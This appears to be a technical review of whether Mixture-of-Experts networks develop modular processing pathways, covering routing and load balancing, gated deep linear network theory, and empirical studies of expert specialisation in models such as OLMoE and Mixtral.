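# Whether modular processing pathways emerge in trained neural networks, and what encourages them

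## Routers, experts and what counts as a pathway

A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) network is a neural network in which some layers contain several separate sub-networks, called experts. Each of these layers also has a router, a small trained component that picks a few of the experts for each input. Engineers mostly choose this design because it lets a model have a very large number of parameters (the numbers set during training) while using only a fraction of them for each input. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call it the dominant choice for scaling up large language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

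If a router sends different inputs to different experts, training might divide the network into pathways, such as one for arithmetic and another for French grammar, each usable without the rest. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such pathways, whether they appear only when training is modified to encourage them, and how much of the apparent evidence for them is real. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what should count as a pathway.

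### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters (also called weights), and passes a new list, called the hidden state, to the next layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate hidden state for each token.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does two things to that hidden state. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the hidden state and leave the old contents in place, so that in the notation of Herbst and colleagues the state $r$ after layer $l$ is

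$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}.$$

An MoE transformer replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of experts. Their output is added to the hidden state, so removing an expert takes one term out of the sum, and the rest of the hidden state still passes to the next layer.

Training uses gradient descent to nudge all these weights together in the direction that lowers the loss, a single number measuring the network's error. For a language model, the loss is mainly the error in predicting the next token.

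### From router scores to a weighted sum

An MoE layer handles a token in three steps. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard formulas. Take a token with hidden state $x$ and a layer with $N$ experts, $E_1$ to $E_N$. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of trained weights, which yields one score $s_i$ for each expert, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

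$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

Next comes top-k routing. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values of $p_i$ and skips the others, which is where the saving in computation comes from. Finally the layer adds up the outputs of the experts it kept, each multiplied by its routing weight. Writing $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of kept experts, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i \, E_i(x).$$

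Here is a made-up case with four experts and $k = 2$.

| Expert | Score | After softmax | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | no |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | no |

If expert 1 returns the list (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (0.64, 0.47). Experts 3 and 4 compute nothing for this token.

Routing designs vary. The two weights in the example add up to 0.88 because the softmax ran before the selection. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) selects first and applies the softmax afterwards, which would give experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Fedus and colleagues set $k$ to 1. The language model trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) has 128 experts in each MoE layer, 8 of which are active for any token. One of the 128 is a "shared"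 expert that runs on every token regardless of the router. Some research models skip the top-k step and give every expert some weight. In those models, an expert with a weight of 0.03 still contributes a little, and the network can depend on that contribution.

The router chooses experts separately at every MoE layer. With four experts and $k = 2$, each layer has six possible pairs, so three layers have 216 possible routes. The pair chosen at one layer influences the choice at the next only by changing the hidden state that the later router receives. A stable route through the network is therefore possible under this architecture, but training has to produce it.

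### Collapse and the load-balancing loss

Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to end up giving large weights to the same few experts every time, a well-known failure of routers. They explained it as a feedback loop. If one expert starts out slightly better by chance, the router sends it more tokens. Gradient descent improves the experts that process tokens, while the unused ones stay close to their random starting values. The first expert's lead grows, so the router selects it even more often.

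This is collapse, and it wastes most of the layer. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, describe the same loop in image classifiers whose groups of neurons compete for inputs. They point out that if every input goes to the same one of $K$ equal modules, the layer keeps roughly $1/K$ of its capacity. The four-expert layer above, which uses two experts for every token, would be left with two working experts and two unused ones.

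The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. In the version by Fedus and colleagues, who send each token to a single expert, $f_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average routing probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same tokens. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i.$$

If four experts are used evenly, every $f_i$ and every $P_i$ is ¼, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If all tokens go to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.97, the penalty is 4 × 0.97 = 3.88. Gradient descent cannot adjust $f_i$ directly because $f_i$ is a count, but it can lower $P_i$, and it does so most strongly for the experts with the largest share of tokens. The penalty is multiplied by a small coefficient and added to the main loss. Fedus and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.1 down to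 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main objective.

Experts can be used equally without specialising. A router that assigned tokens to experts in turn, regardless of content, would satisfy the load-balancing loss perfectly, but this routing would not encourage the experts to differ.

### Inductive bias

The load-balancing loss is an example of an inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines as anything that lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data equally well, so something other than the data has to determine which one training produces. This bias can come from the architecture, a penalty term, the optimisation algorithm, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a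 network during training.

Some biases rule out certain solutions, while others only discourage them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the difference with data points on a straight line. A modeller can allow only straight lines, or can allow very wiggly curves and add a penalty that grows with each higher power of $x$. With the penalty, the fit still comes out straight, but it could bend if the data did. MoE networks contain both kinds of bias. Top-2 routing prevents a token from using three experts, while a penalty for using large experts discourages some routes without ruling any out.

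Every network trains with inductive biases, so pathways that emerge "by themselves" can only mean pathways that emerge from the usual ones. In an MoE model, these include gradient descent and the division into experts, and most MoE language models add a load-balancing loss. The question is whether these biases are enough to produce pathways and, if not, what else is needed.

### Ablation and double dissociation

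Researchers often use ablation to find out what a part of a network does: they disable the part and see what gets worse. In an MoE, they can set an expert's routing weight to zero or prevent the router from selecting it. An ablation has high selectivity if it impairs only the function that the part is thought to serve.

Suppose removing expert A cuts a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 50% but doesn't affect its translation. A might be specialized for arithmetic, or arithmetic might just be more easily harmed by damage of any kind. If removing expert B harms translation but not arithmetic, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

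Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, caution that experiments that damage one site at a time can lead to the wrong causal conclusion, even when they show a double dissociation. For instance, if two experts can each do the same job alone, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless.

### Divided, specialised, reused

The word "modular" covers at least three properties, and a network can have some of them without the others.

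A network's architecture can be divided into parts, which Béna and Goodman call structural modularity. They define it by connections that are much denser within parts than between them. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has separate parts by design.

The parts can also do different jobs, which is functional modularity. Researchers have hoped that divided networks would specialise since at least the 1991 work on "mixtures of local experts", but division does not guarantee specialisation. Rossigneux and Haroun note that a network built from modules can still hold its information in a redundant or tangled form. Specialisation can also emerge without built-in division. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained undivided networks to add or multiply two numbers on request, and found that the middle layers used partly different weights for the two operations.

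Another criterion is reuse, meaning that the same part does the same job wherever that job comes up. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) includes this in its definition, which says that each module has a unique purpose and the network reuses it consistently for that purpose. A second experiment by Csordás and colleagues shows that a network can lack reuse even when it appears to meet the other criteria. They trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each, although one adder would have been enough. After training, they froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. The two subsets hardly overlapped. In a simple feed-forward network, deleting the weights for $a+b$ cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20% but left accuracy on $c+d$ at 94%. Deleting the weights for $c+d$ left accuracy at 21% on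 that sum and 92% on $a+b$. This is close to a textbook double dissociation, even though the network had simply learned addition twice.

An MoE could fail in the same way, with one expert that closes brackets in Python and another that closes them in LaTeX. This duplication may not matter to someone who wants to run only the Python part of a model, but it should matter a good deal to someone who hopes that a skill learned in one setting will carry over to another.

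### Three criteria for a pathway

A pathway is a set of experts across successive layers that a network uses together for a kind of input or task. On a loose reading, every MoE has pathways, because every token passes through some experts. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets three criteria for a pathway and applies them to small networks trained on 82 cognitive tasks.

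A pathway should be consistent, meaning that two models that learn the same tasks should develop structurally similar routes. Any trained network will show some pattern of expert use, and repeating the training shows whether the tasks or the random starting weights shaped that pattern. In most MoEs the experts have identical designs, so expert 3 in one run may do what expert 1 does in the next, and matching them by number would miss this. Cook and colleagues used experts of different sizes, which let them compare how heavily each task used the larger ones.

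A pathway should also be self-sufficient, meaning that the model's performance stays largely intact when the experts outside the pathway are removed. Testing this reverses the usual ablation, because it removes everything except the part of interest.

A network should also have several distinct pathways, each reused for a group of similar tasks. Without this criterion, a collapsed router that sends every input through the same few experts could pass the other two. Its routing could be perfectly consistent from run to run, and the unused experts could be removed without loss, but the network would have only one pathway.

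Not all researchers require all three. In their definition, Wang and colleagues require that subsets of experts work in isolation and together make a strong general model, but not that they be consistent between training runs. Herbst and colleagues examine experts individually and ask whether each has a role that can be described briefly. An expert could pass that test without belonging to any self-sufficient route, so some findings that seem to conflict may be compatible.

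### The competing views

Herbst and colleagues hold that ordinary training already makes experts specialise, though in narrow operations rather than broad subjects such as biology. Cook and colleagues hold that pathways do not form by default and need three added pressures: a routing cost, a scaling of that cost to performance on each task, and expert dropout. Wang and colleagues also find standard training insufficient, and they make all the tokens of a document share a limited pool of experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that specialisation is largely an appearance and that a "standing committee" of the same experts serves every domain. Béna and Goodman hold that specialisation depends on scarce resources and cleanly separable tasks, and that dividing a network into modules is not enough to secure it. Rossigneux and Haroun argue that competition between modules for inputs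 can produce specialisation without labels that assign each module a role. There is also a theoretical reason to expect gradient descent to favour pathways that many tasks share, since a route that serves several tasks receives training from all of them. A network's modules may also lie in directions of activity spread across many units, in which case examining experts one by one could miss them.

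## Why gradient descent tends to produce shared pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) formalizes the intuition that shared pathways learn faster. It analyzes networks simple enough to solve on paper, in which several pathways reduce the same error and the fastest-learning one ends up responsible for nearly all of the reduction. This result is the main theoretical reason to expect reusable pathways to emerge from training alone, with no routing penalty or other added pressure.

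### Gated deep linear networks

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A "deep linear network" has no such function, so it multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The product of those matrices is itself a single matrix, so the network can compute no more than one layer can. Theorists study it anyway because its training is still complicated. The gradient for each layer depends on the weights in all the others, as it does in ordinary deep networks.

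A gated deep linear network adds switches. Saxe and colleagues describe the network as a graph whose nodes are layers of units and whose edges are weight matrices, and they attach a gate to every node and edge. For a given input, a gate of 1 lets activity through and a gate of 0 blocks it. The activity at node $v$ is

$$h_v = g_v \sum_{q \to v} g_q W_q h_{s(q)},$$

where the sum runs over the edges $q$ that lead into $v$, $W_q$ is an edge's weight matrix, $s(q)$ is the node it comes from, and each $g$ is a gate. Every input passes through a purely linear network, but different inputs can pass through different ones, so the whole can compute nonlinear functions. The gates do the job of a router in an MoE, except that nobody trains them. Saxe and colleagues fix them by hand for each input and treat them as part of the data.

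### Learning as a sum over paths

The smallest example is a chain of three weights with the output $w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. Let $s$ be the average of input times target over the training data, and $d$ the average squared input. Gradient descent changes the middle weight at the rate

$$\tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_3 w_1 \,(s - w_3 w_2 w_1 d),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The term in brackets is the remaining error. The factor in front is the product of the other weights on the chain, so $w_2$ hardly moves while its neighbours are close to zero. It speeds up as they grow and stops when the error reaches zero.

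In a larger network, many paths can run through the same edge. A path is a sequence of edges from an input to an output, and it is open only if all its gates are open. Saxe and colleagues show that the training signal for an edge $e$ is a sum with one term for each path $p$ that contains it:

$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} W_{\text{after}}^{\top} \Big[ \Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_{j} W_j \, \Sigma^{x}(j,p) \Big] W_{\text{before}}^{\top}.$$

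Here $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the matrices before and after $e$ on the path. $\Sigma^{yx}(p)$ is the correlation between inputs and targets, counting only the examples on which $p$ is open. The inner sum subtracts what the network already produces at the same output through $p$ and any other path $j$ open at the same time. The gates appear only inside these averages over examples, so each path learns as an ordinary deep linear network would, but on data filtered by its gates.

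One more step removes the matrices. A singular value decomposition splits a correlation matrix into separate input-output patterns, each with a number for its strength. In a dataset of living things, for instance, one pattern might link all the animals to the property of moving. If all paths have the same set of patterns and the starting weights line up with them, the patterns never mix during training. A weight matrix then reduces to one strength $B_e$ for each pattern, which obeys

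$$\tau \frac{dB_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p \setminus e} \Big[ S(p) - \sum_{j} B_j D(j,p) \Big],$$

where $B_{p \setminus e}$ is the product of the other strengths on the path, $S(p)$ is the strength of the pattern in the data, and $D$ plays the role of $d$ in the chain of three weights. This is the neural race reduction, and it is that chain's equation with a sum in front. Suppose two matrices have equally strong neighbours and equally good data, but one lies on ten paths and the other on one. The sum for the busier matrix has ten terms, so it grows ten times as fast.

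The reduction is exact only when the weights start aligned with the patterns. In simulations that started from small random weights, the training curves stayed close to the predicted ones.

### XOR with four paths

The XOR ("exclusive or") task shows what the gates add. It has four inputs, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is 1 if the two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Multiplying each input by its target and adding the results gives zero, so a linear network without gates has no correlation between input and target to learn from, and its best output is 0 for every input.

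Saxe and colleagues gave a gated network four paths and opened a different one for each input. The path for the input (1, −1), which has target 1, is open on a quarter of the data, so its input-target correlation is ¼ × (1, −1), a single pattern with strength $s = \sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.35$. The average squared input along this pattern is $d = 0.5$. During training, the path's overall strength follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at $s/d \approx 0.71$. Since the input has length 1.41, the output becomes 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which matches the target. The other three paths learn in the same way.

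They then trained an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the same XOR task, starting from very small random weights and without supplying any gates. A ReLU unit acts as its own gate, open when its summed input is positive and closed otherwise. In ten runs, the network's loss curve was almost the same as the gated network's, and its hidden units formed four functional types. These results are the main evidence that hand-set gates can describe something that happens in networks without them, although XOR is one of the smallest possible nonlinear tasks.

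### A hundred tasks through one route

In the XOR network each path handled one input, so there was nothing to share. Saxe and colleagues therefore built a setup with $M$ input domains, which might be text, images and sound, and $M$ output domains. Each pairing of an input domain with an output domain is a task, so there are $M^2$ tasks. All of them have the same underlying problem, which is to map each of four items to a list of seven features.

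With $M = 10$ there are 100 tasks. A signal passes through an input, a hidden and an output weight matrix. At one extreme, every task has a dedicated route with its own three matrices. At the other, all 100 tasks share one hidden matrix, and each input or output matrix serves the ten tasks that begin or end in its domain. Let $P$ be the number of tasks that pass through one hidden matrix, so $P = 1$ for dedicated routes and $P = 100$ for full sharing.

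The learning rates follow from counting. Each task makes up $1/M^2$ of the training data, so a hidden matrix that carries $P$ tasks gets $P/M^2$ of the training signal. Those $P$ tasks connect $\sqrt{P}$ input domains to $\sqrt{P}$ output domains. An input or output matrix thus carries $\sqrt{P}$ tasks and gets $\sqrt{P}/M^2$ of the signal. Let $B_1$ be the strength of the outer matrices, $B_2$ that of the hidden one, and $R = S - D B_1^2 B_2$ the remaining error. Then

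$$\tau \frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2} \, R \, B_1 B_2, \qquad \tau \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2} \, R \, B_1^2.$$

For $M = 10$, the factors in front are:

| Tasks per hidden matrix ($P$) | Hidden matrix ($P/M^2$) | Outer matrices ($\sqrt{P}/M^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

At equal weights, the fully shared hidden matrix learns 100 times faster than a dedicated one, and the outer matrices learn 10 times faster. The time needed to learn the whole task shrinks by a factor between 10 and 100.

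Suppose one network contains both kinds of route. They all share the remaining error $R$, so any route that grows reduces it for the others. The shared route removes most of the error before the dedicated routes have moved far from their starting values, which leaves little signal to train them. The dedicated routes stay in the network but contribute very little to its output.

Shared pathways learn faster only if other things are equal, because a pathway's learning speed also depends on how strongly its inputs predict its targets. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which less sharing can be faster. It adds a third number to each XOR input, +Δ if the target is 1 and −Δ if it is −1, so this number alone determines the target. Two pathways are now enough, one for both positive examples and one for both negative ones. But the first two numbers cancel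 within each pair, so a pathway for two examples learns only from the third number, which predicts the target with strength $2\Delta/4$. A pathway for a single example learns from all three numbers, with strength $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two strengths are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. ReLU networks behaved like whichever scheme was faster. Below 0.82 they used four separate pathways, even though two would have solved the task.

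### Routes missing from the training data

A shared route can also handle combinations of input and output domains that were absent from training. Saxe and colleagues trained each input domain with only $K$ of the $M$ output domains. In a simulation with $M = 7$ and $K = 4$, training left out 21 of the 49 combinations, but the network performed all 21 correctly. Each input matrix had learned to map its domain to a common internal code, and each output matrix to map that code to its own domain, so any input matrix worked with any output matrix.

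The gates in this simulation kept one hidden matrix open for every task. This allowed different domains to share a code but didn't force them to, since they could have used different parts of the 64-unit hidden layer. When $M = 10$ and training covered only a few outputs for each input, shared solutions had too small a speed advantage, and error on untrained routes stayed high. The network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes.

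The same threshold appeared with real images. Saxe and colleagues made new tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by rotating the images or shuffling their pixels and by shuffling the labels. This gave up to 10,000 tasks for MNIST and 1,600 for CIFAR-10. At about 40% coverage, the networks were roughly as accurate on untrained routes as on trained ones. For MNIST networks with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a hundredth of their size instead of setting them to zero, about 25% was enough. These tests support the claim about generalisation better than the claim about emergence, because the researchers again provided the one hidden layer that every task went through. The CIFAR-10 images had also passed through part of an image classifier already trained on the full dataset.

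### Starting weights

All of this depends on small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues increased the initial weights, the networks still fitted their training routes but failed on untrained ones. A wide network with large random weights already contains so many random features that it can fit the data by adjusting them slightly. Its representations barely change, so each domain keeps the random code it started with and the domains don't develop a shared one. Theorists call this the "lazy" or neural tangent kernel regime.

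Small differences between the starting weights also affect which pathway learns each feature of the data. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied parallel pathways without gates, so every pathway is open for every input. If a pathway consists of $L$ equal weights $w$ in a row, each weight grows in proportion to $w^{L-1}$. Suppose one pathway starts with weights twice as large as another's. When $L = 2$, they grow twice as fast, which preserves the ratio, but when $L = 8$, they grow 128 times as fast. In deep networks, therefore, each feature typically ends up almost entirely in the pathway favoured by chance differences at the start. The pathways share each feature evenly only in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where those differences vanish.

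The result from Shi and colleagues is compatible with shared pathways, because they asked how many pathways carry one feature, while Saxe and colleagues asked how many tasks use one pathway. A single pathway can carry a feature and still serve every task. Shi and colleagues do show one way that training alone can divide work between pathways. But the division depends partly on chance, and it separates features rather than tasks, so two features needed for the same task could end up in different pathways.

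*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to control specialisation through a network's starting weights instead of leaving it to chance. The simplest network it studies has two hidden neurons, each a pathway with input weights $w$ and one output weight $h$. A pathway's learning speed depends on $\sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$, where $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data and $\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2$ measures how much larger the output weight is than the input weights. If one pathway starts with a much larger $\lambda$ than the other, it can finish learning before the other begins. In nonlinear networks, unequal output weights had the strongest influence on whether one neuron took over. With suitable starting weights, the researchers could make a ReLU network specialise and prevent a sigmoidal one from specialising,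 the reverse of what earlier work had reported.

### Step size and optimiser

The equations so far describe training with infinitely small steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that larger steps can undo the concentration that Shi and colleagues found. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle at a solution only if the sharpness there, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, is below $2/\eta$. At a sharper solution, each step overshoots the minimum and the weights oscillate. Confining a feature to one pathway makes the solution sharp. Spreading the feature evenly over $H$ pathways of depth $L$ multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$, which is about 0.54 for two pathways of 20 layers.

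If the step is too large for the one-pathway solution, training happens in two phases. The feature first concentrates in one pathway, as the small-step theory predicts, and then oscillations move part of it to the other. Kim and Lee saw the same reversal in a small nonlinear network. Practical training often uses steps this large. This spreading works against modularity because neither pathway is self-sufficient when each carries half of a feature.

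The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter more. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing task with seven input and seven output domains but trained only 14 of the 49 routes. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent still learned the common code and generalised to the other 35 routes. The 14 training routes were only 29% of the total, so the 40% threshold evidently depends on the setup. Networks trained with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, fitted the training routes just as well but memorised each one separately and failed on the rest.

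Muon rescales every update so that all its directions have equal size. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first. Muon learns strong and weak patterns together, which removes the differences in speed that the race depends on. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in a two-layer transformer that learned to count in a circle with various step lengths. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the version trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, but the one trained with full Muon did poorly at this. They did not test larger models, but the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, and Dragutinović and colleagues note nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain gradient descent. The sharing bias in Saxe and colleagues' equations may therefore be weaker or absent in the large models that people most want to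 understand.

### Reuse in ReLU networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues then studied partly overlapping tasks in a network that had to learn its own gates. Their ReLU network received an object's name and one of three contexts, and had to produce the object's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. A human designer might have given each context its own module.

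To find out what the ReLU network did, Jarvis and colleagues looked for a gated linear network that matched its behaviour throughout training. The matching network had four pathways. One was open in every context, and the other three were each open in two of the three contexts. The ReLU network had no units devoted to a single context. A gated network with one pathway for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's loss curve. They also proved that, for this task and a single hidden layer, the four-pathway scheme is the only match and the fastest scheme that a ReLU network can implement.

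They call this structured mixed selectivity because each unit responds in several contexts (mixed), but the units still form groups that work as functional modules (structured). With four or five contexts, each of these pathways was open in all contexts but one, so reuse increased with the number of contexts. Adding a second hidden layer left the pattern largely intact, though training became less regular from run to run.

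This arrangement could mislead a researcher running an ablation study. In a network with contexts A, B and C, the three partly shared pathways are AB, AC and BC, each named for the contexts it serves. Removing AC harms performance in A but not in B, where AC is closed, and removing BC does the reverse. A researcher who tested only A and B would find a double dissociation and might conclude that each context has its own module, even though both pathways also serve C. The pathways also depend on each other, because each produces some output that is wrong for the current context and the others learn to cancel it.

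### Clustered data

When tasks have little in common, the same kind of training can produce separate parts. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on data from several clusters. A different direction in the input determined the answer in each cluster, and the networks received no cluster labels. The researchers counted a neuron as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions that mattered for a single cluster.

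They proved that this specialisation happens early in training for a ReLU network with very small initial weights and a particular symmetrical dataset. Each neuron's random starting direction determines its cluster, and all clusters are equally likely. With $K$ clusters, $K \ln(K/\eta)$ neurons are enough to cover every cluster with probability at least $1 - \eta$. For 25 clusters and a probability of 95%, that comes to 156 neurons. The same clusters should therefore form from run to run, though with different neurons in each.

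In experiments with 25 clusters and 4,096 hidden neurons, about 16% of the active neurons in ReLU networks met the standard for specialisation. Randomising the weight directions reduced this share to almost zero. Of the specialised neurons, 66% drew more than half of their activity from their own cluster. Among ReGLU units, which multiply a ReLU by a second weighted sum, 44% specialised, and 96% of those responded mainly to their own cluster. Because most ReLU neurons did not specialise, the theorem's simple description of early training does not hold for the finished network.

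A second theorem by Abedsoltan and colleagues shows a possible advantage of specialists. A network of limited total weight can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, while a method that relies on one global representation cannot. However, the theorem concerns the best-fitting network and doesn't prove that gradient descent finds it. For networks with explicit experts, *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can discover the clusters and divide them among the experts.

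### From shared pathways to distinct ones

Tasks with the same underlying mapping led to one common route, unrelated clusters led to specialised neurons, and partly overlapping contexts led to overlapping pathways. A bias towards sharing therefore doesn't guarantee several distinct pathways, and it can work against them. In the network with $P = 100$, all tasks use one hidden matrix, so there is only one pathway. Path counting also suggests the feedback loop behind collapse in an MoE. Sending everything through one route suits a hundred versions of the same problem, but it would waste most of the experts in a language model that has to handle both arithmetic and French grammar.

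The other large gap is that Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. Their equations therefore show which routes learn fastest once the routes exist, but not whether a router would create them. ReLU networks learn their own gates, but each unit switches separately, whereas a router switches whole experts. A module also may not correspond to single units. Even when a good division of tasks exists, a learned router can fail to find it.

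Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained the gates as well. Their network summed the outputs of several weight matrices, each multiplied by a gate that gradient descent adjusted. Two tasks alternated in long blocks, and the network received no signal marking which task was active. When the gates learned faster than the weights and a penalty kept them positive and limited their total size, each matrix specialised in one task, and the network could switch tasks by changing its gates. Specialisation reinforced itself because a partly specialised matrix gave its gate a clearer training signal, and a closed gate prevented training on the other task from overwriting its matrix.

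Without the penalty and the faster gates, both matrices adapted to the current task and had to relearn it after every switch. So even in a linear network with two tasks, separate modules formed only with added constraints on the gates. The modules also depended on training in long blocks of a single task, while language models usually train on shuffled text.

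## Evidence that experts in language models specialise on their own

Several studies of trained MoE language models have found experts with clearly different functions, even though most of these models are trained without the special conditions that Sandbrink and colleagues needed.

### Which experts process which texts

The simplest check is to count which experts process the tokens from each kind of text. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) did this in *OLMoE* for a model whose weights, data and code they released in full. The model uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so random routing would send each expert 12.5% of the tokens from any source. In the first layer, one expert processed nearly 100% of the tokens from scientific papers. Many other experts processed well over or under 12.5% of the tokens from particular kinds of text. The model used its experts much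 more evenly on general web pages.

These figures give the share of a domain's tokens that pass through an expert, not the share of the expert's tokens that come from that domain. An expert that processes every token in the scientific papers may also process plenty of fiction. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore also looked at individual tokens. In layer 7, one expert handled words for family members, another handled place names, and a third handled units such as GHz. The units expert was active for both scientific papers and computer code, and the family expert was among the most used for books. An expert that appears to specialise in science when tokens are counted by domain may therefore specialise in measurements instead.

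The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also compares expert use across domains. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites it and OLMoE as evidence that different domains activate markedly different sets of experts, but attributes the pattern to the geometry of the hidden states, not to the router.

### The Mixtral exception

Mistral AI's Mixtral model has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, expected to find experts for subjects such as biology or philosophy, but saw no obvious pattern by topic. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy documents used the experts in very similar proportions at every layer. Only a collection of mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. The choice of experts did depend on the form of the text. For example, the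 router always sent the indentation in code to the same experts.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the cause is "upcycling", in which every expert starts as a copy of the feed-forward network in an existing model without experts. The eight experts start out identical and may never diverge much. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also think this is likely, but nobody has retrained Mixtral from random weights to check.

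The small number of experts could matter too. *ReMoE* (2024) reports that most experts in an ordinary eight-expert model were used about equally across six text domains. With a router based on the ReLU function instead of the usual one, a single expert in a middle layer received more than half the tokens from scientific papers, code and a technical question-and-answer site. Eight experts are enough for domain specialisation, but ordinary routing may not produce it.

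Topic may also be the wrong thing to measure. An expert that closes brackets would be useful in both philosophy and biology texts, so it would look unspecialised in a count by subject. This can't fully explain why Mixtral's experts look unspecialised, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that they were also less specialised than OLMoE's for individual tokens.

### Describing what an expert does

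Herbst and colleagues argue that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of specialist. They first compared neurons in 12 models, six with experts and six without. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs or LaTeX fractions, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons. The classifiers did better on the models with experts, especially when they could use only one neuron. They also did better on OLMoE than on a related model without experts that used seven times as many parameters per token.

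This comparison gave the MoE models more chances to succeed, because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but from only 32 layers in the larger related model. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it, so part of the sorting was done before the test.

They then tried to describe whole experts. A router may select an expert that contributes almost nothing, so they measured an expert's influence on a token by the length of its weighted output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, where $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 short passages in which this number peaked, along with the next tokens that the expert's output favoured. The model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert, and a second language model used it to try to distinguish 10 new passages in which the expert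 was active from 10 in which other experts were.

Herbst and colleagues did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored the second model's answers with F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that were correct with the share of actual positives it found. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1. Some descriptions were very narrow. One Qwen3 expert, for example, handled Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Others described a grammatical function, such as continuing a phrase after "and" or "or".

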